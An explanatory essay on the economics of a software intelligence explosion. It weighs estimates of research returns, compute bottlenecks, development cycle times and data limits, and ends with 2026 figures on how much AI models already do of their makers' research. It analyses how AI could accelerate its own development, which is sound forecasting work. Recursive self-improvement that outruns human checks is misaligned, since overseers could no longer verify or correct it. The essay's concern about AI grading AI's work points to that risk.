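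The two cases differ much more later on. When r is 0.7, another nine doublings take about 60 years. When r is 1.39, the doublings get shorter so quickly that infinitely many would fit into 19 months. Nobody expects that to happen, but it shows how much the outcome depends on r, which researchers can measure only roughly.

### What the records show about r

In a 2025 study for Epoch AI, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill estimated r, the number of times software quality doubles when research effort doubles. An r of 2 would mean that quality quadruples with each doubling of effort. Ho and Whitfill used the number of papers published each year in three fields as a proxy for research labour, and compared this with how fast each field's software had improved.

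| What researchers measured | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Papers on language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Papers on computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Papers on reinforcement learning | about 1.2 | 0.38–2.71 |
| OpenAI's staff and compute | about 0.96 | not given |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

The ranges for the first three rows are 90% intervals, and only the one for language models lies entirely above 1.

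Paper counts are a poor measure of research effort because they can leave out relevant work from other fields. Language models, for example, rely on residual connections (shortcuts between the layers of a network), an idea that came largely from computer vision. A count of papers on language would not include that research. Ho and Whitfill think this omission probably makes r look too low, because research in universities has grown more slowly than research in AI companies. If effort grew more slowly than the paper count, each doubling of effort produced more progress.

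For the fourth row, they used OpenAI's growth between 2022 and 2025 instead of papers. Each year, staff grew about 2.3-fold and spending on compute about 3.7-fold, while training efficiency in the field improved about threefold. If we give compute two-thirds of the weight, as they do, r is just below 1. But whether r exceeds 1 depends on which published estimate of recent efficiency gains we use. With the sixfold annual improvement that Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, r is about 1.6.

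Ege Erdil and colleagues produced the chess estimate in 2024. Chess has the best data of the five and the lowest r. Programs play so many rated games that researchers can track their strength from year to year instead of relying on one average growth rate. However, chess programs improved for decades mainly through hand-written search methods, so they may be a poor guide to systems that learn.

Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden started from an earlier estimate for computer vision and adjusted it step by step in Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025).

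| Reason for the adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting figure for training efficiency in computer vision | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also produces more capable models | 2.8 |
| Fine-tuning, better tools and better prompts add further gains | 4 |
| Experiments stop getting more compute each year | 3 |
| Some past methods worked only because hardware had grown | 1.7 |
| The easiest discoveries will be gone before AI takes over | 1.2 |

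Each adjustment has a sensible reason, but its size is partly a guess. The second row doubles r because small machine-learning experiments and studies of human productivity suggested multipliers of about 1.7 and 2.5. Without that step, the final figure would be 0.6, and progress would slow down.

Forethought gives r a range of 0.4 to 3.6 and puts the chance that progress will accelerate at about 60%. That percentage follows directly from the range, because the simulation draws r uniformly on a logarithmic scale, where 58% of the range lies above 1. The 60% figure reasonably summarizes what the researchers believe, but it adds no evidence to the guesses behind the range.

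Besides r, the pace of progress in Forethought's simulations depends on a sudden jump at the start, when AI takes over all the research and software progress becomes 8 times faster in the median case. In the example above with an r of 0.7, a jump of that size would shorten nine doublings from nine years to about 14 months, even though each would still take longer than the one before. Largely because of this jump, Forethought estimates about a 60% chance of at least three years of overall AI progress in one year, and about a 20% chance of ten years' worth.

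Most of these estimates come from years when developers were adding chips very quickly. Ho and Whitfill calculate that holding compute fixed would cut r by two-thirds and put all their estimates below 1, if experiments need compute as much as their figures imply.

### An exponent above its limit

The λ of 1.40 in the 17-month calculation is suspiciously high. It means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, as if each newcomer made everyone else more productive. That can happen in a small team that lacks an important skill, but it's hard to believe of a whole field. In the standard model, λ is at most 1, because people who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work.

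Ho and Whitfill agree that such values are unrealistic. They explain that the data are too limited to estimate λ and β separately, but they hope that the ratio is still about right. This hope is reasonable, because when research effort and software quality both grow at steady rates, we can estimate the ratio from the records but not the size of either parameter. For example, a λ of 1.40 with a β of 1.01 fits the records just as well as a λ of 0.70 with a β of 0.505.

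Only the ratio determines whether progress accelerates, but how quickly it accelerates depends on the difference, λ − β. At a given ratio, this difference is smaller when both numbers are smaller. The table keeps r at 1.39 and the first doubling at 4.5 months.

| λ | β | Time for nine doublings | Time until progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 17 months | 17 months |
| 1.00 | 0.72 | 21 months | 23 months |
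| 0.60 | 0.43 | 27 months | 37 months |

With Forethought's λ of 0.6, progress still accelerates, but it takes about three years to become ten times as fast, rather than 17 months. The software also has to double 20 times instead of about nine, a roughly millionfold improvement, and it may reach a limit first. The 17-month figure is therefore too short for an r of 1.39, unless AI researchers make one another more productive.

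### More researchers or better ones

The equation treats researchers as interchangeable. As Tadepalli (2026) points out in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, this oddly implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models.

Tadepalli's own model divides research into tasks and separates two kinds of progress. Capability is the share of tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much work each chip does on those tasks. Research needs every task, and doing more of one only partly makes up for doing less of another.

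If only efficiency improves, the tasks that AI can't do limit research output. Suppose AI does 90% of the tasks at no cost, so people can concentrate on the other 10%. If no task could substitute for any other, research output could rise at most tenfold. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses, the limit would be about 370-fold. That limit is very high, but research output can exceed it only if AI takes over some of the remaining tasks.

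If only capability improves, AI takes over more tasks with the same computing power, and the number of AI researchers stops growing.

Both kinds of progress therefore have to be fast enough, and each has its own r. Tadepalli combines four estimates of past progress and estimates that efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff at leading companies grew about 2.4-fold. On a logarithmic scale, these are rates of 0.92 and 0.86, so r for efficiency is 0.92 / 0.86, or about 1.07. This means each doubling of research effort has made AI about 2.1 times as efficient, barely more than the factor of 2 needed to keep progress from slowing.

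The figure for capability comes from the time horizon, a measure by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR times people on a set of software and research tasks, then finds the task length at which an AI succeeds half the time. Since 2023, that length has doubled every 131 days. Tadepalli attributes 46% of the growth to software and the rest to extra compute. In METR's tasks, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that remained for people. Together, these figures give a return of 3.45, far above the threshold.

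Tadepalli then ran the calculation 200,000 times with different plausible input values. The 95% interval was 0.45 to 2.52 for efficiency and 0.60 to 8.22 for capability. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of the simulations. Only efficiency was too low in 37%, only capability in 7%, and both in the remaining 7%.

Tadepalli warns that 49% is not the probability of an explosion. The percentage depends on the chosen ranges, above all the one for efficiency, where the published estimates differ by more than a factor of ten. One of the four estimates measures how fast the price of running models at a fixed level of performance has fallen, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware. Used alone, it would give a return of about 1.4. Another, which counts only improvements that work equally well at any scale, would give 0.1. An explosion never happened in the fifth of simulations with the slowest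 efficiency growth, but it happened in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

The result for capability looks more secure, but it relies on METR's tasks, which take people at most 16 hours. Choosing a research direction and pursuing it for a year is a different kind of work, and Tadepalli has to assume that the pattern among short tasks holds for long ones. Even if long tasks make up as much of research as the most pessimistic value in Tadepalli's range implies, the return on capability falls to about 1.4, which is still enough.

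The model leaves out the compute that experiments use, so it may be too optimistic. It may also be too pessimistic, because it treats an AI with better judgement than any human researcher as merely a more efficient one. Its useful finding is that acceleration isn't guaranteed just because AI can do more and more tasks. The cost of running the AI also has to keep falling fast enough, and the records show that it has barely done so, if at all.

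### How long each round takes

The equations so far treat improvement as continuous, so every small gain immediately helps produce the next. In the 17-month example, the ninth doubling takes only 16 days, but training a leading model takes about three months. Ho and Whitfill point out that even infinitely many researchers as good as Alec Radford couldn't make infinite progress in five minutes, because they would have to wait for their experiments.

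Ord calls the time it takes to go around the loop the generation time, and shows that it determines whether growth can approach infinity by a fixed date. Growth does this in Solomonoff's 1985 model of AI speeding up Moore's law. The AI researchers in the model run on the computers they improve, so each doubling of speed takes half as long as the one before. The first takes two years, the second one year, and the third six months, which means infinitely many doublings happen within four years. The growth curve therefore has a vertical asymptote at four years, meaning that it rises without limit as it nears that date.

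The curve can become vertical only if rounds keep getting shorter, with no minimum length. If every round takes at least a week, only a finite number of rounds fit before any given date. Each adds a finite amount, so the curve never becomes vertical, however much the AI gains from each round.

An AI's ability can grow faster than any exponential and still be finite after every round of improvement. Suppose that each round raises ability by the square of its current value. Starting from 1, it goes to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and then more than 3 million. The factor by which ability multiplies grows each round, whereas in exponential growth it stays constant.

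Ord shows that growth can outpace every exponential without reaching infinity in a finite time. Many economic models treat acceleration and a vertical asymptote as the same thing because they use an equation of the form dA/dt = c × A^r, with Ord's r, in which any growth faster than exponential does reach infinity in a finite time. But if each AI researcher becomes slightly more productive as the total number grows, the speed of progress might instead be proportional to A × log(A), which gives acceleration without an asymptote. Such growth is rare among continuous models but normal when each round takes some minimum time.

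The practical difference may be small at first. Suppose that in the 17-month example the speed of progress could change only once every three months, when a new model finished training. Nine doublings would then take about 20 months. The delay would remove the asymptote at 19 months, but the software would still double eight more times between months 21 and 24.

Ord expects an intelligence explosion to start at the steady pace of human research, then accelerate as AI does more of the work and each round of improvement gets shorter. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, he expects progress to settle into a new exponential at machine speed, then slow as the software approaches its limits.

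Some rounds of improvement take only seconds, because an AI can rewrite the code around a model that quickly. Ord expects these gains to run out quickly if the model itself stays the same, which fits the experiments with frozen models, where gains levelled off. New pretraining methods take months to show results, so they probably limit how fast large improvements can come.

Ord also concludes that measuring r over a few years can't settle whether growth will reach an asymptote, because that depends on the whole future course of the curve. If an AI's ability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, it would seem to be heading for infinity, but if that pattern continued, it would still be finite on every future date. Measuring r today can therefore provide evidence for an explosion (if r is above 1) or against one (if r is below 1), but not proof.

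### How strong the loop is now

Fast progress is not a sign that AI is driving it. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, makes this point with a reproduction number, which resembles the one for an infectious disease or Yudkowsky's k for a nuclear reactor:

R = χ × a / σ

Here, a is how much a gain in the AI's research ability raises the productivity of later research, χ is the share of that benefit that survives until the next system is in use, and σ is how quickly further progress gets harder (this σ is not the elasticity of substitution). If R is above 1, the effect of an improvement grows from one cycle to the next. A company can double its staff or its chips and advance much faster without changing R. R can also pass 1 without anyone noticing, because the extra growth is slow at first.

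The length of the development cycle limits how fast an improvement's effect can multiply. By Burtsev's formula, if R is 1.5 and a cycle takes six months, the effect takes at least about ten months to double. With a three-month cycle, the minimum is about five months. Burtsev also shows that several companies might pass the threshold together even if none of them does alone, because each learns from what the others publish and sell.

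In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) tried to find out how strong the feedback is at present. They represent AI development as a network of causes and give each link an elasticity, the percentage by which the effect changes when the cause rises by 1%. The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities around it. Suppose, for example, that a 1% gain in AI ability leads to 0.5% more useful research, and that 1% more useful research leads to a 0.8% gain in ability. The initial 1% gain then leads to a further gain of 0.4%, which leads to another of 0.16%, and the effect dies out.

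Their rough calculation suggests that the feedback isn't yet strong enough to sustain an acceleration, though it appears to be getting stronger. In a note for METR, two of the researchers call the numbers a loose first draft. They are least sure of the most important link, which is how much a more capable AI speeds up the discovery of better algorithms. They list several reasons why an acceleration might fade, but they don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming and can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

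The technologist and novelist Ramez Naam is more sceptical, and calculates that the loop is 5 to 10 times too weak to sustain itself. But this gap could close as AI does more of the work. If AI supplies 10% of a company's research effort and people supply the rest, a 1% rise in the AI's contribution raises the total by only 0.1%, so the feedback is ten times weaker than it would be under full automation. If AI supplies 20%, the feedback is five times weaker. A loop that would only just sustain itself under full automation would therefore look 5 to 10 times too weak while AI did between 10% and 20% of the work.

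This reply shows only that a weak loop today could become strong later. If r is below 1 even under full automation, the feedback will strengthen as AI takes over more of the research, but not enough to make the loop strong.

### Thorstad's doubts about growth

Thorstad doubts that rapid growth would last through enough doublings for an explosion, because good ideas get harder to find. Drug research is one example, and Moore's law is another. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found in 2020 that doubling the number of transistors on a chip took 18 times as much research effort as it had in the early 1970s.

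But the same example shows that progress could accelerate even as ideas get harder to find. Research effort grew 18-fold, or about 4.2 doublings, while the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times over the same four decades or so. Each doubling of effort therefore brought about five doublings of output, so r was about 5, even in a field known for diminishing returns. If computer chips had supplied all the labour for designing better chips, and nothing else had limited progress, it would have accelerated.

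This reply has two weaknesses. First, Bloom and colleagues measured effort by spending, which includes equipment as well as people, and Chan and colleagues point out that r is lower when only labour can grow, as in the software-only case. Second, computer chips were an exceptional success, and the same research implies an r of about 0.3 for the American economy as a whole. AI software has so far behaved more like chips than like the average industry, but that may not last, so Forethought's last adjustment lowers r.

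Thorstad also argues that exponential increases in computing power have often brought only linear gains in performance, for example in chess. Ord replies that this depends on the scale. Chess ratings are logarithms of a player's strength. A program whose rating rises by the same number of points every year multiplies its odds against a fixed opponent by the same factor every year, so its progress is linear in rating and exponential in odds. Nobody has shown which measure is closer to what we mean by intelligence. This uncertainty removes one argument against an explosion, but it also makes it just as hard to show that intelligence itself is growing exponentially.

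### What gets lost in each round

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects AI to help build its successors but calls the process "lossy self-improvement", because friction uses up part of the gain in every round. An agent may write code ten times as fast, but someone still has to check the code, find the chips to run it and decide whether the result matters.

In Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, Lambert writes that AI is getting better at many tasks rather than becoming superhuman at a few. He expects much of what AI could do 1–5% of the time in 2025 to work 95% of the time within a few years, without transforming the fields where people use it.

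Losses don't necessarily stop the loop. Burtsev's formula already includes them through χ, the share of each benefit that survives. If R would be 2 without losses, the loop can lose up to half of every gain before improvements begin to die out. If R would be only 1.1, a 10% loss is enough to stop it. Since most central estimates of r are not far above 1, Lambert's objection is serious even if the friction he describes is modest.

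His point about breadth is less of an obstacle. Research consists of many different tasks, so an AI that becomes reliable at nearly all of them is much closer to doing the whole job than one that is brilliant at a few. Tadepalli calls this kind of progress "capability," and it has been fast.

But 95% may not be reliable enough. If a project has 20 steps and the AI gets each one right 95% of the time, it completes all 20 without a mistake only about 36% of the time. At 99%, it succeeds about 82% of the time. The last few percentage points could therefore matter more for automating research than the progress from 5% to 95%, unless the AI can find and correct its own mistakes.

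## Whether software research stalls when hardware is fixed

Even an AI researcher that never made a mistake would have to test its ideas, which usually means training models. Nobody can reliably work out on paper whether a new training method will beat the old one, so researchers try both and compare the results. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of the computation OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to the final training of models it released, while the rest went to experiments and other runs that didn't directly shape a product.

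If the number of automated researchers grew a thousandfold on the same chips, each would have a thousandth as much computation for experiments. They could run smaller experiments, but some ideas work only in large models. Sceptics of a software intelligence explosion add that later discoveries take more experiments than earlier ones, so progress would slow even after AI learned to get the most from every experiment. Whether they are right depends on how well careful thought can replace experiments.

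### Labour and compute in one formula

Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, use it to combine compute for experiments, K, and research labour, L, into a single quantity of research output, F:

F = (γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

The weight γ says how much compute matters relative to labour. Suppose the weights are equal (γ = 0.5) and K, L and F all start at 1. If σ is 0.5, the formula simplifies to:

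F = 2 / (1/K + 1/L)

A hundred times the labour then raises output to 2 / 1.01, or 1.98, and even unlimited labour can only double it. If σ is 2, the formula becomes:

F = (0.5 × √K + 0.5 × √L)²

A hundred times the labour now raises output to 5.5², or about 30. The table gives the increase in output for other values of σ, with compute held fixed.

| σ | 100 times the labour | A million times the labour | Unlimited labour |
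|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.71 | 3.9 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 0.83 | 6.0 | 24 | 32 |
| 1 | 10 | 1,000 | No limit |
| 2 | 30 | 250,000 | No limit |

When σ is above 1, whether progress accelerates depends on r, as before. When σ is below 1, Whitfill and Wu show that progress can explode only if ideas get easier to find as software improves. If ideas did get easier to find, a fixed team of humans could also set off an explosion, which they think is implausible.

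The case where σ is exactly 1 lies in between. Fixed compute never stops progress completely, but extra labour achieves less than it would if compute also grew. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimate that compute accounts for about two-thirds of OpenAI's research spending. That leaves labour with a third of the weight, so their estimates of r fall by two-thirds when compute stays fixed.

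A ceiling on the speed of research doesn't by itself prevent large gains. With a λ of 1 and a β of 0.72, r is 1.39 when nothing limits labour. Suppose the next doubling of software quality would take 4.5 months at today's research output. If output never grew, each doubling would take 1.65 times as long as the last, and nine doublings would take 51 years. If AI labour raised output to its ceiling at once, nine doublings would take 26 years with a ceiling of 2 times today's output, nine years with 5.7 times, and 19 months with 32 times. So a σ of 0.5, which gives the ceiling of 2, would make software-only progress very slow, but a σ of 0.83, which gives the ceiling of 32, would still allow a large gain within two years.

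### Two estimates from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure σ using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period, so if compute can easily replace labour, the companies should have bought a lot more compute per employee.

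Counting compute in calculations gave a σ of 2.58, which means that compute and labour replace each other easily. But useful experiments may have to be nearly as large as the leading models, which kept growing. Counting compute as the number of such experiments a company could run gave a σ of −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

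The two answers differ because calculations got cheaper while large experiments got more expensive. If the price of a calculation falls to a tenth and the largest training run becomes 100 times bigger, an experiment as large as that run costs ten times as much as before. Suppose a company spends a growing share of its budget on compute over the same period. We can say that it bought far more calculations once they were cheap, which suggests that compute can replace labour. We can also say that it kept paying for large experiments as they became expensive, which suggests that nothing can replace them.

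The data are too weak to choose between these descriptions. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed it was a third of training compute at every company in every year, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. This assumption holds the number of large experiments constant, and they warn that it could make the second estimate badly wrong. The headcounts also include staff who don't do research, and many of the wage figures come from job advertisements and salary websites.

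Whitfill and Wu describe their checks as giving similar results, but when they calculated the price of compute differently, their first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which is on the other side of the threshold. Adding the size of the largest training runs also changed the answer, which they point out shouldn't have happened if the simple version were correct. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

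### Davidson's replies

Tom Davidson gives the fullest answer to the compute objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). Economists' estimates of σ in other industries range from about 0.45 to 0.87, which would limit AI research to between 2 and 100 times its present speed. Davidson thinks a limit below 10 times is implausible for AI and that σ most likely lies between 0.83 and 1.

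One reason is that economists usually estimate σ from cases where the ratio of labour to equipment changed by about a factor of two, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. Most estimates also cover short periods, but over longer periods companies find new ways of working that suit the inputs they have. Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AIs might do this within weeks.

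The estimates also reflect the number of workers but not how clever they are. In a survey that Davidson cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one, rather than its median one. Their median guess was six times faster. Better researchers could design more informative experiments and stop unpromising ones early.

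Davidson's most important point is that better software lets a fixed number of chips run more experiments. If models need half as much computation to train, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability.

This doesn't help if the experiments have to use a large share of the company's chips. Davidson replies that researchers may be able to extrapolate from ever smaller experiments. He adds that the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI chips over the past decade. The world could therefore run fewer and fewer experiments as large as those runs, but software progress didn't slow down. With a fixed stock of chips, the largest run would stop growing too, so the number of large experiments wouldn't fall.

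Two parts of Davidson's case are weaker. He gives labour and compute equal weight, and calls the choice less important than σ. But if compute has two-thirds of the weight, as Ho and Whitfill's spending figures suggest, the ceiling at a σ of 0.83 drops from 32 to about 8, which is below the minimum he finds plausible. He also argues that labour can replace compute, using the extreme example of unlimited AIs simulating experiments by doing the arithmetic in their heads. But those AIs would also run on chips, and a language model uses vastly more computation to do a sum than a chip needs to do it directly. The formula treats labour and compute as separate, but automated researchers and their experiments have to share hardware.

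Davidson gives a 10–40% chance that software alone will increase effective training compute at least 100,000-fold in under a year, despite the limits on compute. That threshold is high, since the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4 took roughly a thousandfold increase. Even if the limits on compute rule out such a fast increase, software could still produce very large gains over several years.

### Old inventions that gained value as models grew

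Davidson's argument from the past decade assumes that steady progress came from a steady supply of new discoveries. Some of that progress may instead have come from a few old discoveries that became more valuable as developers added chips. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) tested this explanation on language models, starting from an earlier estimate that training efficiency rose 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023.

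The researchers first trained small models with and without particular inventions, and measured how much computation each version needed to predict text equally well. Most inventions made less than a twofold difference. All of them together, including the switch from the LSTM to the Transformer, cut the computation needed by a factor of only 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains gives 21.7, so their effects partly overlap.

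The researchers then trained LSTMs and Transformers of several sizes. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale, from about 8 times at an easy level of text prediction to 29 times at a harder one. They extended the trend to the amount of computation developers typically used for notable models in 2023.

| Change | Estimated efficiency gain at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352 times |
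| Better balance between model size and amount of training data | 3.7 times |
| Other changes | 2.6 times |
| All together | About 3,360 times |

The gains in the first two rows depend on scale and together make up 88% of the total gain in logarithmic terms. At a much smaller scale, the decade's software progress might amount to a gain of only about 20 times, less than the 32 times that Moore's law would have provided.

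The exact numbers are uncertain because the largest Transformer in the experiments had only 29 million weights, so the figures for 2023 extrapolate far beyond the data. The study also leaves out reinforcement learning and the newest models. But when Gundlach and colleagues raised or lowered the measured difference in scaling between the two architectures by 25%, the two scale-dependent changes still accounted for most of the gain.

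If Gundlach and colleagues are right, estimates of r from these years are too high. They consider a series of models that share one modern design but use more compute each year. The design seems to get about 63% more efficient every year when it is compared with an LSTM, even though nobody has improved it. It is always twice as efficient as an ordinary Transformer.

Suppose that research effort doubles every year and measured efficiency doubles every eight months. Efficiency then doubles 1.5 times for each doubling of effort, so r appears to be 1.5. But if larger training runs were responsible for raising measured efficiency by 63% a year, r would be only about 0.8, and progress would slow on fixed chips. Chan and colleagues make the same criticism of existing estimates, including those behind their own calculation of a tenfold acceleration.

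A developer whose chip supply stopped growing would keep the gains it already had at its current scale. It could also get a large, immediate gain from another invention as good as the Transformer. But inventions like that are rare, and small experiments can miss them, because a method that looks only slightly better in a small model, or even slightly worse, might be far better in a large one.

Extrapolating from small models has already led to one expensive mistake. In 2020, OpenAI researchers used small models to work out how developers should divide extra computation between bigger models and more data. Their rule gave too little to data, and DeepMind corrected it in 2022. Later researchers blamed both the small size of the models and avoidable mistakes, such as leaving some of the weights out of the count. The episode therefore supports both sides, because small experiments misled a leading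 laboratory, but better analysis might have got the right answer from them. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, Josephson identifies whether important improvements carry over from small models to large ones as a key point of disagreement about a software intelligence explosion.

The pattern might also change if the supply of chips stopped growing. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that researchers may have found methods suited to large scale because they expected ever larger training runs. An AI with a fixed stock of chips would have more reason to look for methods that use them more efficiently. That seems likely to help, but nobody knows how many such methods exist.

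### Data that no computer can check

An AI with enough chips may still lack suitable training data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* raises the possibility that most software progress came from better data rather than better algorithms. If so, Ho and Whitfill say, a software intelligence explosion would look less likely.

For pretraining, the evidence for this is limited. Gundlach and colleagues report that most older collections of web text were within a factor of three of one another in training efficiency, though the makers of one newer collection claim a tenfold gain. Both are modest next to a 22,000-fold total. These figures don't cover the data developers use after pretraining, such as practice tasks written by experts. AI companies now spend billions of dollars a year on outside data, according to *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an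 article on the news site Transformer.

In mathematics, programming and much of AI research, a model can produce its own training data because a computer can check the results. Simulated environments that reward success extend this method to other tasks. Both methods use computation, so if the hardware is fixed, less computation is left for experiments.

The method is much harder to use when no quick check exists or when the knowledge exists only in people's heads. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the AI policy organisation GovAI, told Transformer that AI research depends on such unwritten knowledge, including how to judge which projects are promising and how to run huge computing clusters. Reed expects that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera and described their work aloud, collecting enough data and learning to use it would take many months. Peter McIntyre, whose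 company builds practice environments for AI developers, says a shortage of human experts already limits the work. The software-only question holds human labour fixed, so that shortage would remain.

Davidson argues in the same article that AI needs so much data only because its learning algorithms are poor. A teenager learns to drive in about 20 hours, while the self-driving company Waymo needed many orders of magnitude more practice. If an AI found an equally efficient way to learn by practising on tasks that a computer can check, it might need only a few examples from other fields. Reed replies that better learning can't make up for data that doesn't exist, including the results of studies nobody has carried out.

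The teenager is good evidence that much more efficient learning is possible, although he or she had spent 16 years seeing and moving before those 20 hours. We can't infer from the example how long an AI would take to discover such a method. Until it did, we should expect the fastest improvement in mathematics, programming and parts of AI research. Cunningham and colleagues show that algorithms could keep improving at an accelerating pace in these areas while broader abilities lag behind.

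### Shorter training runs and slower chains of discovery

More chips could shorten a three-month training run, up to a point, but an AI confined to software has to use the chips it already has more efficiently. Eth and Davidson expect efficiency gains to make both training runs and experiments progressively faster.

A developer can use a gain in software efficiency to shorten training runs or to train more capable models, but using more of the gain for one leaves less for the other. With software nine times as efficient, it could train an equally capable model in ten days instead of three months, or take the full three months and train a model with nine times the effective compute. It could also use three times the effective compute and finish in one month.

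Another option is to keep improving one model through post-training instead of training a new one from scratch. Chan and colleagues suggest this as a possible workaround but say it is unclear how much a model can improve this way.

Extra researchers also can't speed up steps that have to happen one after another. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* discusses a model by the economist Philip Trammell that includes this limit. In the model, the amount of research that can usefully happen at once depends on how good the software already is. Suddenly adding many AI researchers would therefore achieve much less at first than the standard equation predicts. The limit would loosen as the software improved, so it might delay an acceleration rather than prevent one.

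### Giving research teams different amounts of compute

More argument about σ is unlikely to settle much, because budgets, teams and models all grew at the same time in the past data. Ho and Whitfill propose separating their effects by giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much each group improves the software. Whitfill and Wu also plan randomised trials to measure σ.

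To estimate σ well, the trial should vary labour as well as compute. Suppose some teams get ten times the labour with the usual compute, and others get ten times both. With equal weights on labour and compute, ten times the labour alone should raise research output 1.8 times if σ is 0.5, and 4.3 times if σ is 2. Ten times both should raise it tenfold in either case. Actual progress would probably rise less because researchers duplicate one another's work, but results from the teams with ten times both would show how large that loss is.

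Cunningham and colleagues point out that an AI company could do this itself, though at great expense. Using AI agents instead of human teams would cost less. An even cheaper option would be to ask the company's research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. Their guesses would be rough, but no company has published even those in a useful form.

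Researchers have already built some of the tools needed to test whether software research stalls when hardware is fixed. *RSIGym* (2026) is a test environment that charges an AI research agent for generating data, training models and evaluating them, and stops the work when the money runs out. Researchers can change the budget while keeping everything else the same. In *TasteVal* (2026), an AI chooses experiments for a separate coding agent to run, and tries to get the best score it can with 40 hours on one H100 chip. Repeating the test with 10, 20 and 80 hours would show how much choosing experiments well can make up for having less computing time.

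Existing results can't show whether software research stalls when hardware is fixed, because compute use varied for reasons other than hardware limits. In 312 runs of AI coding agents, *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) found that runs using more of their compute budget tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of 0.55 after accounting for agent and model. But an agent may use more compute because its search is going well. The 95 runs that used less than a quarter of their budget still completed all 40 permitted experiments, because the agents chose methods that needed less compute.

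To test what extra spending on agents can buy, METR had agents try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small public language model. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but Cunningham and colleagues report that progress nearly stopped after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors kept finding improvements at a cost of roughly $2,500 for each 1% of extra speed. The agents' spending covered both their thinking and their experiments, so we can't tell from this result which of the two limited their progress.

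A trial on small models would also not show whether its discoveries work in large ones. The researchers would have to retest each team's best ideas at 10, 100 and 1,000 times the original scale, and only a few companies have enough chips for the largest test. If ideas from the teams with little compute kept as much of their benefit as the other teams' ideas did, fixed hardware would be much less of an obstacle than sceptics expect.

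## How much AI already speeds up its own development

AI agents already do much of the daily work at the companies that build them. Anthropic and OpenAI published figures on this in 2026, and METR spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic measuring how fast the company's models were improving. No company has run a randomised trial of compute budgets.

### What the companies counted

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, gives the first detailed figures. Anthropic traced the authorship of each line of code merged into its main codebase, and attributed more than 80% of the lines merged in May to its model Claude. In March, it polled 130 of its research staff about Claude Mythos Preview. The median estimate was that they produced about four times as much as they would have without AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic thinks the true gain was somewhat smaller.

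In September, Anthropic added an index of how much of its research and development Claude does. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* describes a scale from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works entirely on its own. At AL4, Claude "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a high-level instruction while people supervise. By August, 26% of the work had reached AL4 and none had reached AL5. About 90% was at least a "collaboration", in which Claude does large chunks of the work under close human direction, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic says its model Claude is helping to build the next version*.

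OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), also from September, measures how heavily researchers use agents. In mid-August, OpenAI's agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a person worked. The median researcher used more than $600 worth of model output a day at public prices, and the heaviest-using tenth used more than $7,000. OpenAI believes it now has an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

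| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Merged code written by Claude (Anthropic) | A few per cent, early 2025 | Over 80%, May 2026 |
| Code merged per engineer per day (Anthropic) | 2024 level | 8 times as much, spring 2026 |
| Success on the most open-ended coding tasks (Anthropic) | 26%, late 2025 | 76%, May 2026 |
| Research and development that Claude leads (Anthropic) | Under 1%, February 2026 | 26%, August 2026 |
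| Agent workdays per human workday (OpenAI) | Below 1, before June 2026 | 3.1, August 2026 |

All of these measures rose quickly, but some are weaker evidence than they seem. Another copy of Claude judged whether the coding sessions had succeeded, and Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to grade AI's work. An agent workday also isn't the same as a researcher's workday, because an agent can run for eight hours and produce nothing useful, or finish in an hour what would take a person a week. People still intervened at least once in more than half of the successful OpenAI tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up only a tiny part of what the agents wrote.

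### Eight times the code

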